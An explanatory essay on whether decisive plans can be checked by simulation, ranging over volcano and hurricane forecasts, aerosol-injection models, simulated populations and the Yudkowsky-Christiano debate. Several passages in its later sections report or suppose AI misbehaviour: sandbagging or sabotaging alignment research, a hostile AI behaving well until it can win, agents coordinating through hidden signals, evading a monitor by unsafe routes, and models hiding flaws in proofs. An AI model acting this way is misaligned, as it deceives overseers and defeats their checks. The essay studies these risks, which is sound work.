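Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The gas forms droplets there that reflect sunlight. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) used a NASA climate model to forecast the effect. They had to assume how much light the droplets would block, and chose nearly twice the figure for an eruption in 1982. They forecast a dramatic but temporary break in global warming.

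The forecast was for about half a degree Celsius of cooling. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in the journal *Science*, found that the temperature reports for 1992 matched it. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* had described the forecast as a test before the outcome was known, so nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the result.

*The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, by Parker, Wilson and colleagues, reports measured surface cooling of up to 0.5°C for some months in mid-1992. It also reports that changes in the winds warmed parts of the continents in the two northern winters after the eruption, which the model did not fully reproduce. The global average temperature depends largely on how much sunlight the droplets reflect, which is fairly simple physics. Regional weather also depends on the winds, which are much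 harder to calculate.

Hurricanes have provided far more tests of forecasts than this single eruption. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) compares forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The AI model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

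The official forecasts were steadier than the AI model's. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, the AI model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped about from run to run. James Franklin, formerly of the hurricane center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

People have different reasons for trusting these two models. Hansen's model works from the physics of the atmosphere, so a physicist can question its assumptions one by one. The DeepMind model finds patterns in past weather. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the model doesn't use the equations that govern the atmosphere, and that forecasters don't know why it is right or wrong. Physics still contributes indirectly, since a hurricane center official pointed out in The Straits Times'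 *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models produced the baseline on which developers trained the AI models.

Forecasters rely on the DeepMind model because they can check its forecasts against what each storm does within days. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the center's science officer gives more weight to the model's results over a whole season than to its results on any one storm. The center also tested AI tools thoroughly before using them for real decisions, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).

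Scoring also exposes bad models. A European AI model predicted the paths of the 2025 storms very well, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple historical average. Scoring only the paths would not have revealed this fault. The model's developers have since written a correction, which cut the error to a third when they applied it to the same storms. Someone who simulates a decisive plan has no results from earlier decisive plans to reveal a similar fault.

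### A plan to cool the whole planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection would deliberately imitate the Pinatubo eruption by using aircraft or other equipment to put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere every year, offsetting part of global warming. Like a decisive plan, it would affect everyone and nobody can try it at full scale first, so researchers judge it mainly by simulation.

Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, report simulations of one version of the plan in four climate models. Injection runs from 2035 to 2084 at 30 degrees north and south of the equator. Each year, a control program adjusts the amount to hold the world's average temperature at its 2020–2039 level.

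The four models give almost the same cooling for a given amount of gas. For every million tonnes injected per year, the world is cooler by 0.11°C, with a standard deviation across the models of only 0.01°C. This looks like strong evidence, but Lee and colleagues warn that it may not mean the figure is accurate. It is a product of two others:

cooling per tonne = (light blocked per tonne) × (cooling per unit of light blocked)

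In two of the models, the droplets block more light per tonne than in the other two, but each unit of blocked light cools the planet less. These differences offset each other, so the two pairs of models can agree on the cooling per tonne even though at most one pair can be right about both quantities.

All four models also represent the droplets in a similar way, and two use versions of the same code. Developers have adjusted or checked the models against Pinatubo. The eruption was a real test of Hansen's forecast, but it is a much weaker test of a model since altered to reproduce it. It was also a single event, whereas the plan would keep adding gas for fifty years. According to Reflective's *Expand GeoMIP*, only seven models take part in comparisons of this kind, while the main international comparison of climate models includes more than 100. With so few, researchers can't reliably tell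 real uncertainty about the climate from the quirks of particular models.

The simulations share some broad effects. Land cools more than the sea, rainfall outside the tropics returns to roughly its earlier level, and the world as a whole gets slightly less rain than before. The simulations differ most on the outcomes that many people would care about most.

*Rain in the tropics.* Even without the plan, warming shifts the tropical rain belt south in one model and north in another. Injection offsets some of these changes, worsens others and adds new ones, in a pattern that differs from model to model. Rainfall is hard to predict partly because the droplets also heat the air around them, which can reduce rain regardless of how much the surface cools. Someone judging this plan would need to know whether the rains will fail in a particular country, whereas the check in *Science* covered only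 a global average in 1992.

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light. *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection* (Bednarz, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports an ozone loss of 1–2% in all three of its models. Earlier simulations, which placed the injection at the equator, had shown an increase, so changing one detail of the plan can reverse the direction of a side effect. *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) compares five models given identical droplets. All five showed a global ozone loss in the first three decades, although the heating of the tropical lower stratosphere differed by up to 4°C between them. The direction of the ozone change in the lower polar stratosphere was not consistent.

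The droplets fall out of the air within a year or so. If injection suddenly stopped, the climate would return to roughly its state without the plan in one to two decades, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). The damage would depend on how much warming the droplets had been offsetting. A climate model can calculate the effects of a stop in 2060, but not whether a war or an election will cause one.

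The choice of model also affects which plan looks best. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, searched for the best places to inject aerosols in two of the models. The best plan concentrates on lower latitudes in the American model and high latitudes in the British one, mainly because the pattern of greenhouse warming differs between them. They also found a set of four latitudes that does reasonably well in both. Choosing a plan that works in both models is sensible when nobody knows which is right, though it protects only against errors that the two models don't share.

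Brody and colleagues expect the uncertainty to shrink once injection begins. People could then correct the plan, though perhaps slowly. In its summary of the briefing, the Royal Society estimates that instruments would detect the droplets within days and their effect on the planet's energy balance in about a year, while a confident measurement of the change in surface temperature might take decades.

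Most of the Royal Society's favourable conclusions also assume that countries act together. If one country injected gas in only one hemisphere, rainfall in the tropics could change a great deal. Researchers can choose to simulate that case too, but the climate models don't contain governments, so researchers can't use them to estimate how likely a country is to act alone or what its neighbours would do if their rains failed.

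### Simulated people

Some researchers hope to fill this gap by using language models to simulate the people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which answered a long social survey as each person. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

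Later tests had less favorable results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from their detailed earlier answers, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed data helped to predict how people differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of the average answer. *SimBench* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets from surveys and experiments to measure how well models reproduce the spread of answers in a group. The best model scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 means it did no better than assuming that every answer is equally common, and 100 means a perfect match.

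These figures are consistent with GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 on the results of survey experiments, because that test was about the average effect of a message. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but not when the outcome depends on what one president does on a particular night.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's. That could matter more for a decisive plan than the low correlation. The worst reactions to such a plan would probably come from unusual people. A simulated population that is too uniform would contain too few of them, so a checker could run the simulation a thousand times and see a calm response every time.

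War games come closer to testing how a government would respond. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play out an invented crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same roles. The models' decisions were broadly similar to the experts' but differed in many details and could be more aggressive. The models in all these tests are much weaker than those of late 2026, which may well do better. But even a model that imitated the experts perfectly would only show how experts play a game, and nobody has a record of how governments behave after losing all their advanced computers.

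### When a policy changes the pattern it relies on

A model that predicts people's past behaviour perfectly can still fail when someone acts on its predictions. People's behaviour depends partly on their expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

Suppose that unemployment in some country follows the rule

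unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

For decades, people expect inflation of 2%. In years when it happens to reach 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. An economist studying the records sees that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and infers that inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. The government tries this, but people soon come to expect 6%, the two terms in the bracket cancel, and unemployment returns to 5%. The economist described the past correctly, and more records from the same period would not have helped, because expected inflation never changed during it.

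The aerosol simulations contain a similar assumption. Lee and colleagues use the same future greenhouse gas emissions with and without the plan. The Royal Society mentions a concern that even considering the plan could weaken efforts to cut emissions. If that happened, the droplets would have to offset more warming, and a sudden stop would do more harm than the simulations indicate.

Lucas's remedy was to predict people's behaviour from what they want and how they form expectations, instead of projecting past behaviour forward. This is an improvement, but it requires knowing what a government would come to believe after an unprecedented event. Physics doesn't have this problem, because physical systems don't form beliefs. Hansen's forecast did not change how droplets reflect light, and publishing a hurricane's predicted path does not change its course. Simulation is therefore most reliable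 for the parts of a plan that involve only physical things, at least where conditions stay close to those already measured.

### A planner that goes where the model is wrong

Even when nobody reacts to a plan, a strong planner can take a model outside the conditions in which it was tested. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with board games, where the model can be compared with the true rules.

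In one method, a language model writes a program that contains the rules of a game. To test the program, a computer plays random games by the true rules and checks whether the program predicts the result of every move. If the program passes, a planner uses it to look ahead and choose moves in real games.

The main experiment uses a small chess-like game on a five-by-five board. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins, where otherwise it would be a draw. This rule decides about half of the games between competent planners, but only about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, because their blunders usually end the game sooner.

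A program that lacks the rule can get a perfect score on the test, and it is right about more than 98% of the states the planner visits. To measure the harm, Aguilar Martín had a planner without the rule play against one that had it. The planner scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both had the rule, across 4,800 games in total and counting a draw as half a win.

He then had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, write 20 programs from instructions that omitted the rule. Nine passed the test, and planners using them scored 34.5%, compared with 49.9% for planners using the true rules. No program passed in the ten cases where the rule happened to decide one of the random test games.

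The chance that a test misses a rule is easy to calculate. If the rule matters in a share r of random games, N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Write κ for the loss that the missing rule causes in real play. Then

expected loss = κ × (1 − r)ᴺ.

When r is 2.5%, a test of 40 random games has a 36% chance of missing the rule, and a test of 200 has only a 0.6% chance, so a longer test would solve the problem here. But if the rule matters in one random game in a million, it takes about three million games to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. κ could still be just as large, because it depends on how often good play, not random play, reaches the rule.

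Aguilar Martín built this case deliberately, and it was not easy to find. In smaller games with complete rules, every program that passed the test was also right, or very nearly right, in the states the planner visited. He also tried adding other rules, mostly to Connect Four, but any rule that strongly affected good play also came up often in random play. The failure occurs only if good play often reaches states that random play hardly ever reaches. Decisive plans probably meet this condition, since they are meant to create a situation the world has never been in.

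### Tests that would catch the error

A second game, Beacon, makes the gap as wide as possible. Each player has a hidden type and must make eight safe moves in a row to survive. In the last round, the players guess each other's type from the moves they have seen. Players who know the rules always reach that round, but two random players reach it once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote a model that is correct everywhere except in the last round, where it reverses the opponent's type. In 2,000 random games, the test compared 8,156 of the model's answers with the truth and found no errors. The planner that used the model then lost all 1,200 of its real games, while planners with a correct model drew every time.

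Two changes to the test expose the fault.

- *Include competent play.* Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a planner that knew the true rules. The test then found four errors and rejected the model. The model under test had no part in choosing the moves, so it could not steer the game away from its own mistake.
- *Search for a counterexample.* A program that explored the game by always following the longest line of play found the error after 17 positions. This was quick because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially, and a search that finds nothing proves nothing unless it has covered them all.

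Playing whole games against a good opponent and counting the wins would also have revealed the problem in both games.

The language model could not necessarily fix the error once it was found. In the chess-like game, Aguilar Martín showed models 54 real examples of the missing rule at work, but they did not work it out. In another trial, the feedback stated the correct result next to the program's wrong one, and all 12 programs still lacked the rule at the end. When he put the rule into the instructions, a model wrote a correct program on its first attempt. In these experiments, somebody had to know the rule already, though newer models may be better at inferring rules.

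Each of these tests also compares the model with the true game. People who simulate a decisive plan have no true game to compare against, and no trusted player who already knows how the world works. They can make a plan in one model and try it in another, as Brody and colleagues did. They could also record which predictions the planner used and concentrate real experiments on those. Aguilar Martín proves that the loss from a faulty model can't exceed the probability that the planner queries the model where it is wrong.

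For aerosol injection, some of these experiments are possible. Lee and colleagues cite a recommendation for small laboratory and outdoor trials to determine how the droplets form and grow, one of the processes that the four models treat too similarly. If the planner instead relied on a prediction that a certain government would back down, the checker would learn little from a small trial, and the trial would warn that government of the plan.

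## Whether plans simple enough to check are too weak

People can accept a mathematical proof without running a trial or forecasting how a government will react. A planner that output only a proof would therefore avoid most of the difficulties of checking a plan, as long as the proof was enough to save the world. Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo in a debate that if proving some theorem would save the world, proving it would immediately become the obvious line of research. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* reprints his example, in which aliens promise an aligned superintelligence to anyone who gives them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. He thought a fairly shallow program might find the proof by memorising a huge number of proof patterns and searching very deeply, without pursuing goals of its own.

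Somebody has to name a theorem that matters. One candidate is a theorem about alignment, but Soares doubts that anyone could state a useful one. He considers a program that receives a description of what each action leads to and returns an action. Suppose the theorem is that the program always picks the best action if the description is true. A program that goes through every possible action and picks the best would satisfy the theorem, but nobody could run it.

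A limit on computing time would make the theorem harder to satisfy and the program more useful, but somebody would still have to describe the world accurately and simply enough for a computer to use, work out what each action leads to, and judge how good each result is. Soares thinks that anyone who could write all this down would have mostly solved alignment, and could explain how to build an aligned system without the theorem. He allows that a much simpler theorem might be central to some pivotal act, but he had not heard of a candidate.

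### What superhuman theorem provers change

Since the Riemann proof, the prover in Yudkowsky's example is no longer hypothetical, but the theorem still is. People who can state a precise question about alignment may now get a proof in days. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* argues that the bottleneck could move from solving problems to posing them. It recommends accepting only formally verified results, because most current models hide or play down the flaws in proofs they can't complete.

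Stating the problem formally is difficult even when the goal is just to make money. *a list of things i might do with a proof oracle* suggests asking for the stock-trading strategy that would have been most profitable on past prices. A commenter replied that many items on the list are not easily stated in mathematical logic, and that the hard part would be finding a theorem that earned money. In a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, another writer guesses that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution. Most of that research was done before anyone could get proofs on demand, so it is weak evidence about what people could do with them now.

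The new provers also differ from the shallow specialist Yudkowsky had in mind. Claude is a general assistant that also writes software and talks with people. Yudkowsky warned, in a reaction quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should also make AI better at making AI. It is unclear how far they will carry over. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. But if Yudkowsky is right, a developer who can prove a useful theorem about alignment may have little time to apply it before more dangerous systems arrive.

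### Could people have found what they can check?

Theorems are a special case of a wider question, which is whether any output can be both checkable and decisive. The argument that none can be has a short form:

1. If people can check a plan, they could have found it themselves.
2. If they could have found it, they would already have used it.

*Conclusion:* people have already used every plan they can check, so no new plan is both checkable and decisive.

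Yudkowsky's own version is narrower because its premise is about people understanding all of a plan's effects, not checking a particular claim about it. In *AGI Ruin* he describes a pivotal output that people could check first as another form of "pivotal weak act", an act by an AI weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop every dangerous AI. He thinks that no such act exists and that there is no reason to expect one.

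The short form uses "could have found" in two senses. If it means finding the plan with unlimited time, step 1 is true, because people could find any short text they can check by going through every possible text. But step 2 is false, because nobody has had time to use everything they could eventually find. A proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols, for example, is one of about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ candidates. If "could have found" means finding the plan in the time available, step 2 is more plausible, but step 1 fails whenever searching takes much longer than checking.

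It fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist who had not yet seen Claude's proof, said "I don't think any human was about to find this", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. A mathematician named Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but he says it is far from ready. Even if his proof turns out to be right, people searched for one for more than 160 years, while computers checked Claude's within a day of its release.

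A proof does not act on the world, so nobody has to foresee its effects. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) calls mathematics an exceptional case where the gap between what people want and what they can measure may disappear. For plans that act on the world, a counterexample can show at most that people can check some important property of a plan they would not have found.

Treaties can have this feature. Suppose a treaty limiting AI development has 30 disputed clauses, with three possible versions of each. That allows about 200 trillion drafts, far too many for diplomats to discuss. If a planner finds one that every government prefers to having no treaty, each government can read it and decide whether to sign, so nobody has to trust the planner's prediction that they will accept it. The governments still have to judge the treaty's effects over twenty years, and a planner that searches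 for drafts they will sign may find one whose harms they overlook. But the example shows that step 1 can fail outside mathematics, at least when the hard part is finding a plan that the people involved will accept.

### Would people have used it already?

People often know what to do but don't do it. In October 2026 two critical flaws became public in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known about the problem for two years. They were not concerned about it at first, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The organisation behind PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

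A known plan may also need more work than people can supply. For example, Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard's team had already been working towards. In such cases an AI only has to do a familiar kind of work faster, without discovering anything that people can't understand, and people can check the work by familiar methods.

Yudkowsky answers that people can't solve the problem now because they face about equally capable opponents who don't want them to. A plan that works only if nobody resists is no use against them, and if they have similar AI systems, extra labour will help both sides. This makes step 2 fairly convincing for plans to defeat a rival by force, but it is much less convincing for plans that rivals would like to succeed, such as finding a cheap method that makes everybody's AI safer.

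### Outputs that a machine can check

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* discusses what people might safely get from an AI they don't trust if a program releases only answers that provably meet a mathematical specification. The table gives the post's ratings.

| Output | Possible to obtain this way? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software and hardware designs, software flaws, broken ciphers | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
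| More capable AI components | Probably | No |
| AI designs that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |
| Designs for molecular machines | Unclear | Clearly |

These are one writer's guesses, but they suggest a more limited form of the claim that checkable plans are too weak. The outputs that are easiest to specify would probably not be decisive, and nobody knows how to specify those that might be. According to the post, the main obstacle is a lack of mathematical definitions.

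It also responds to the worry that a hostile AI would choose, from all the designs that meet the specification, one with a hidden harm. People ask for the shortest design, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short, so only one answer is correct. They extract it with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether any design has fewer than 1,000 characters, then whether any has fewer than 500, and later whether the shortest one begins with an A.

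A checking program accepts each answer only if the AI responds correctly to questions picked partly at random. This method, called an interactive proof, can verify some claims that have no known short certificate, including the claim that no shorter design exists. The shortest design may still be harmful if the specification is poor, but the AI could not have chosen it for that reason.

The AI can still refuse to answer. If it can answer ten separate requests, it can choose among 1,024 patterns of answers and refusals, and people may build very different things depending on which requests succeed. The post calls this a potentially fatal problem. People could decide in advance what to ask next in every case, but they would need a complete strategy of their own to do so, and would then need the AI only to fill in the technical details.

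*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* describes such a strategy. In it, the users of a mathematical AI would earn at least $100 billion with it, pay for an international organisation that looks for dangerous AI research, and then persuade governments to support a ban. The post puts the annual budgets of two American intelligence agencies, the NSA and the CIA, at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund both for about four years. A commenter pointed out that these are two plans, one to make money and one to save the world with it. A proof checker could help with some of the first, but the ban depends on what governments do, which can't be proved mathematically.

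### Alignment research as a candidate

Alignment research might be both checkable and decisive, because its results could make later, more powerful systems safe. In a 2025 essay on automating this research, Carlsmith considers how people could judge the work of AI systems that are about as good as the best human researchers. How well people can judge this work depends on what they can check it against.

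- *Experiment.* Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it. Others can repeat the experiment and test its predictions. Carlsmith compares this to biology and physics, where people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad, and experiments on AI models run much faster than most experiments in those fields.
- *Formal methods.* People can check a proof even if they could not have written it. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that verifying systems in general quickly becomes too hard to compute, although restricted systems and properties may be manageable.
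- *Argument alone.* Some work concerns dangers that have not appeared yet, overall strategies, or whether the evidence adds up to a good case that a system is safe. People can think and argue about it, but they don't see the answer before they have to decide. Carlsmith puts philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates in the same group, and people in those fields disagree for a very long time.

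He proposes using the experimental work to help people judge the arguments better. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields could then question the AI, and experimenters would check whether the physicists arrived at the published results. Experimenters could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, as in Leike's experiments with summaries. If one kind of AI help works on many such tests, people have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

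People may be able to check some results that they could not have found themselves. For example, an AI may need months of searching to design a repeatable experiment, but people can still confirm its result in a day. Enough results of this kind might together be decisive, though no single one would be.

Yudkowsky's main objection is about the AI that does the research. He thinks that work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous because of that power, however people obtain it, so a weak, safe AI couldn't do it. If he is right, the AI might do harm before it hands over its results, or separately from them, but people might still be able to check the results. Christiano expects AI systems to be useful for alignment well before they are catastrophically dangerous, since they can suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes.

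People must eventually decide whether the research is good enough to build a much more powerful system, and they have to rely on argument alone. Carlsmith points out that developers can start again if a mistake in ordinary AI research ruins a training run, but they may not be able to after a mistake in the case for a system's safety. He also warns that an AI with aims of its own might hold back its best research or sabotage it.

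Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that mostly experimental work could produce AIs good enough at research to help with the rest. He expects a safe superintelligence to require more work that can be checked only by argument. Many pieces of alignment research can therefore be checked, but at least one of the decisions that would make it decisive cannot be checked in the same way.

### Many contributions instead of one act

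In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects the search for one decisive act. As alternatives, he mentions research, demonstrations of the danger, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already taken the easy opportunities to make money or improve technology, an unaligned AI that arrives later will find fewer of them.

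Christiano also thinks that carrying out Yudkowsky's examples would provoke the people they are supposed to protect. A laboratory powerful enough to destroy the world's graphics processors could dictate a new political order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Using ordinary means to persuade governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

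Modest contributions help most when many developers adopt them. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 67%. A method that halves a developer's risk lowers this to 63% if only one developer uses it, and to 41% if all five do. Three such improvements, each used by everyone, would lower it to about 12%, even though none of them is decisive alone.

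The same arithmetic explains Yudkowsky's impatience with modest projects. In point 7 of his essay, he imagines using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter, and says this would be nice but would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. If careless developers ignore a contribution, it does not reduce the risk they pose, and each new developer adds to the total. Christiano's alternative needs methods cheap enough for nearly everyone to adopt, or laws that require them. The contributions must also be safe in combination, since people will have checked most of them separately.

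### What happened when everyone patched at once

Fixing software flaws is a contribution of this kind because it leaves a hostile AI with fewer computers to break into. In 2026, AI systems found so many flaws that repairing them tested what happens when people make many small changes at once. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier.

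The PHP flaws were among the most urgent of the year. Researchers at the security company Calif found them with the help of an AI model, though a person decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). PHP's maintainers rushed out fixes on 21 October after the details leaked. American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

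On 17 November the NSA's internal network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching the PHP flaws had caused some systems to "not come back up", according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The agency described the outage as a temporary problem during scheduled maintenance and said its essential work continued. The network was running again by the next day.

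Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had serious failures within a few days of the NSA outage, but they are poor evidence about patching. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that only the NSA outage had been publicly tied to AI. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports differing official explanations for the others, including a server bug, overloaded old equipment and a faulty internal update. In Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), Senator Mark Warner says there is good reason to think the outages were unintended results of efforts to make systems safer, but the government and the companies reported no evidence of a link.

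A patch can remove a flaw as intended and still stop another program that relied on the old behaviour. In IT Brew's *PHP raises questions on how (and when) to patch*, one security executive said that having the patch is the easy part, and another said that organisations must test whether every system downstream still works. If each fix independently has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something, an organisation that installs 63 fixes has about a 6% chance of at least one breakage, while one that installs 1,235 has about a 71% chance. These figures leave out problems that arise only when fixes interact, and 1,235 fixes form 761,995 possible pairs, too many for anyone to test.

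Waiting is also risky, because attackers may exploit some flaws within days. Observer says technology teams have to choose between a quick fix that might break the system and a tested one that leaves it exposed for longer. ITPro reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins through the PHP flaws about three weeks after the patch, so some of the haste may have been unnecessary. But many organisations could not easily tell whether they were safe even after patching, and outside scans gave both false alarms and false assurances of safety.

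*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of AI agents that carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study in a narrow field and needs repeating, but it gives a reason not to judge a whole plan by the share of its steps that pass inspection.

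Individually checked parts are safe together if each part's guarantee holds no matter what the other parts do. Two patches on the same network may not meet this condition, but two published alignment experiments usually do, because one researcher's result can't make another's computer fail. A decisive strategy made of many contributions would be easier to check if most of them were independent in this way, and if people tested the others together before relying on them.

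### Checking before, during and after

Because no test of a change can cover everything, careful engineers check it more than once. For a patch, this might go as follows.

- *Before.* They install it on a copy of the system and run tests.
- *During.* They install it on a few real machines, watch them, and stop if anything goes wrong.
- *After.* They look for damage across the whole system, and restore the old version if they find any.

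Suppose that one change in ten is harmful, and that people check changes before, during and after they are carried out. If each check independently catches 80% of the harmful changes that reach it, only 0.08% of changes do lasting harm. If people can't undo a change, the last check comes too late to prevent the damage, and the figure rises to 0.4%. If they also can't stop halfway, as with a pivotal act carried out all at once, only the check made in advance can prevent the damage, and the figure rises to 2%.

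Carrying out the act in stages helps only if a trial produces results before opponents respond. Yudkowsky writes in point 11 that nobody gets 1,000 failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. If the machines destroyed 1% of the chips as a trial, the owners of the rest would learn about the plan and could hide or defend them.

Monitoring can also fail because the machines multiply too quickly. Suppose they double in number every hour and people need a day to notice a fault, agree that it is serious and send the signal to stop. By then there will be nearly 17 million times as many machines as when the fault appeared. The planner could design them to copy themselves more slowly, or to wait for permission after each doubling, but either change would also give opponents more time.

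Some dangers may not appear in small trials. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would behave perfectly until it was powerful enough to win. Both hostile and safe AIs would pass every small trial, so after 100 successes the chance that this one is hostile would still be 20%. Checking its messages may not help either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites evidence that agents can coordinate through hidden signals in ordinary text.

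Yudkowsky thinks many alignment problems will follow this pattern. In point 13, he guesses that about half of these problems will first appear after AI systems have begun to deceive people deliberately. He accepts that researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weaker systems. But they would have to predict which problems are coming, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work in more powerful systems.

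Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, but he thinks they can learn a good deal before then, for example by building small examples of deception now and testing ways to detect it. He argues that the later problems hardly matter if people fail to solve deception, and that they can study those problems openly if they succeed. He also expects developers to keep training AI systems as their abilities gradually increase, so that no single step has to take a system from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful. His view seems right if progress is gradual and developers stop when a test fails. Christiano worries that they may not stop, because companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment.

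Checking a plan in stages also takes time. If people need six months to observe the results of each stage, a developer with the two-year lead that Yudkowsky expects would have time for only four. A treaty that slowed all developers at once would allow more stages, and governments could introduce its limits one at a time, inspect the results and change the rules. But they would have to agree to the treaty before those extra stages could take place.
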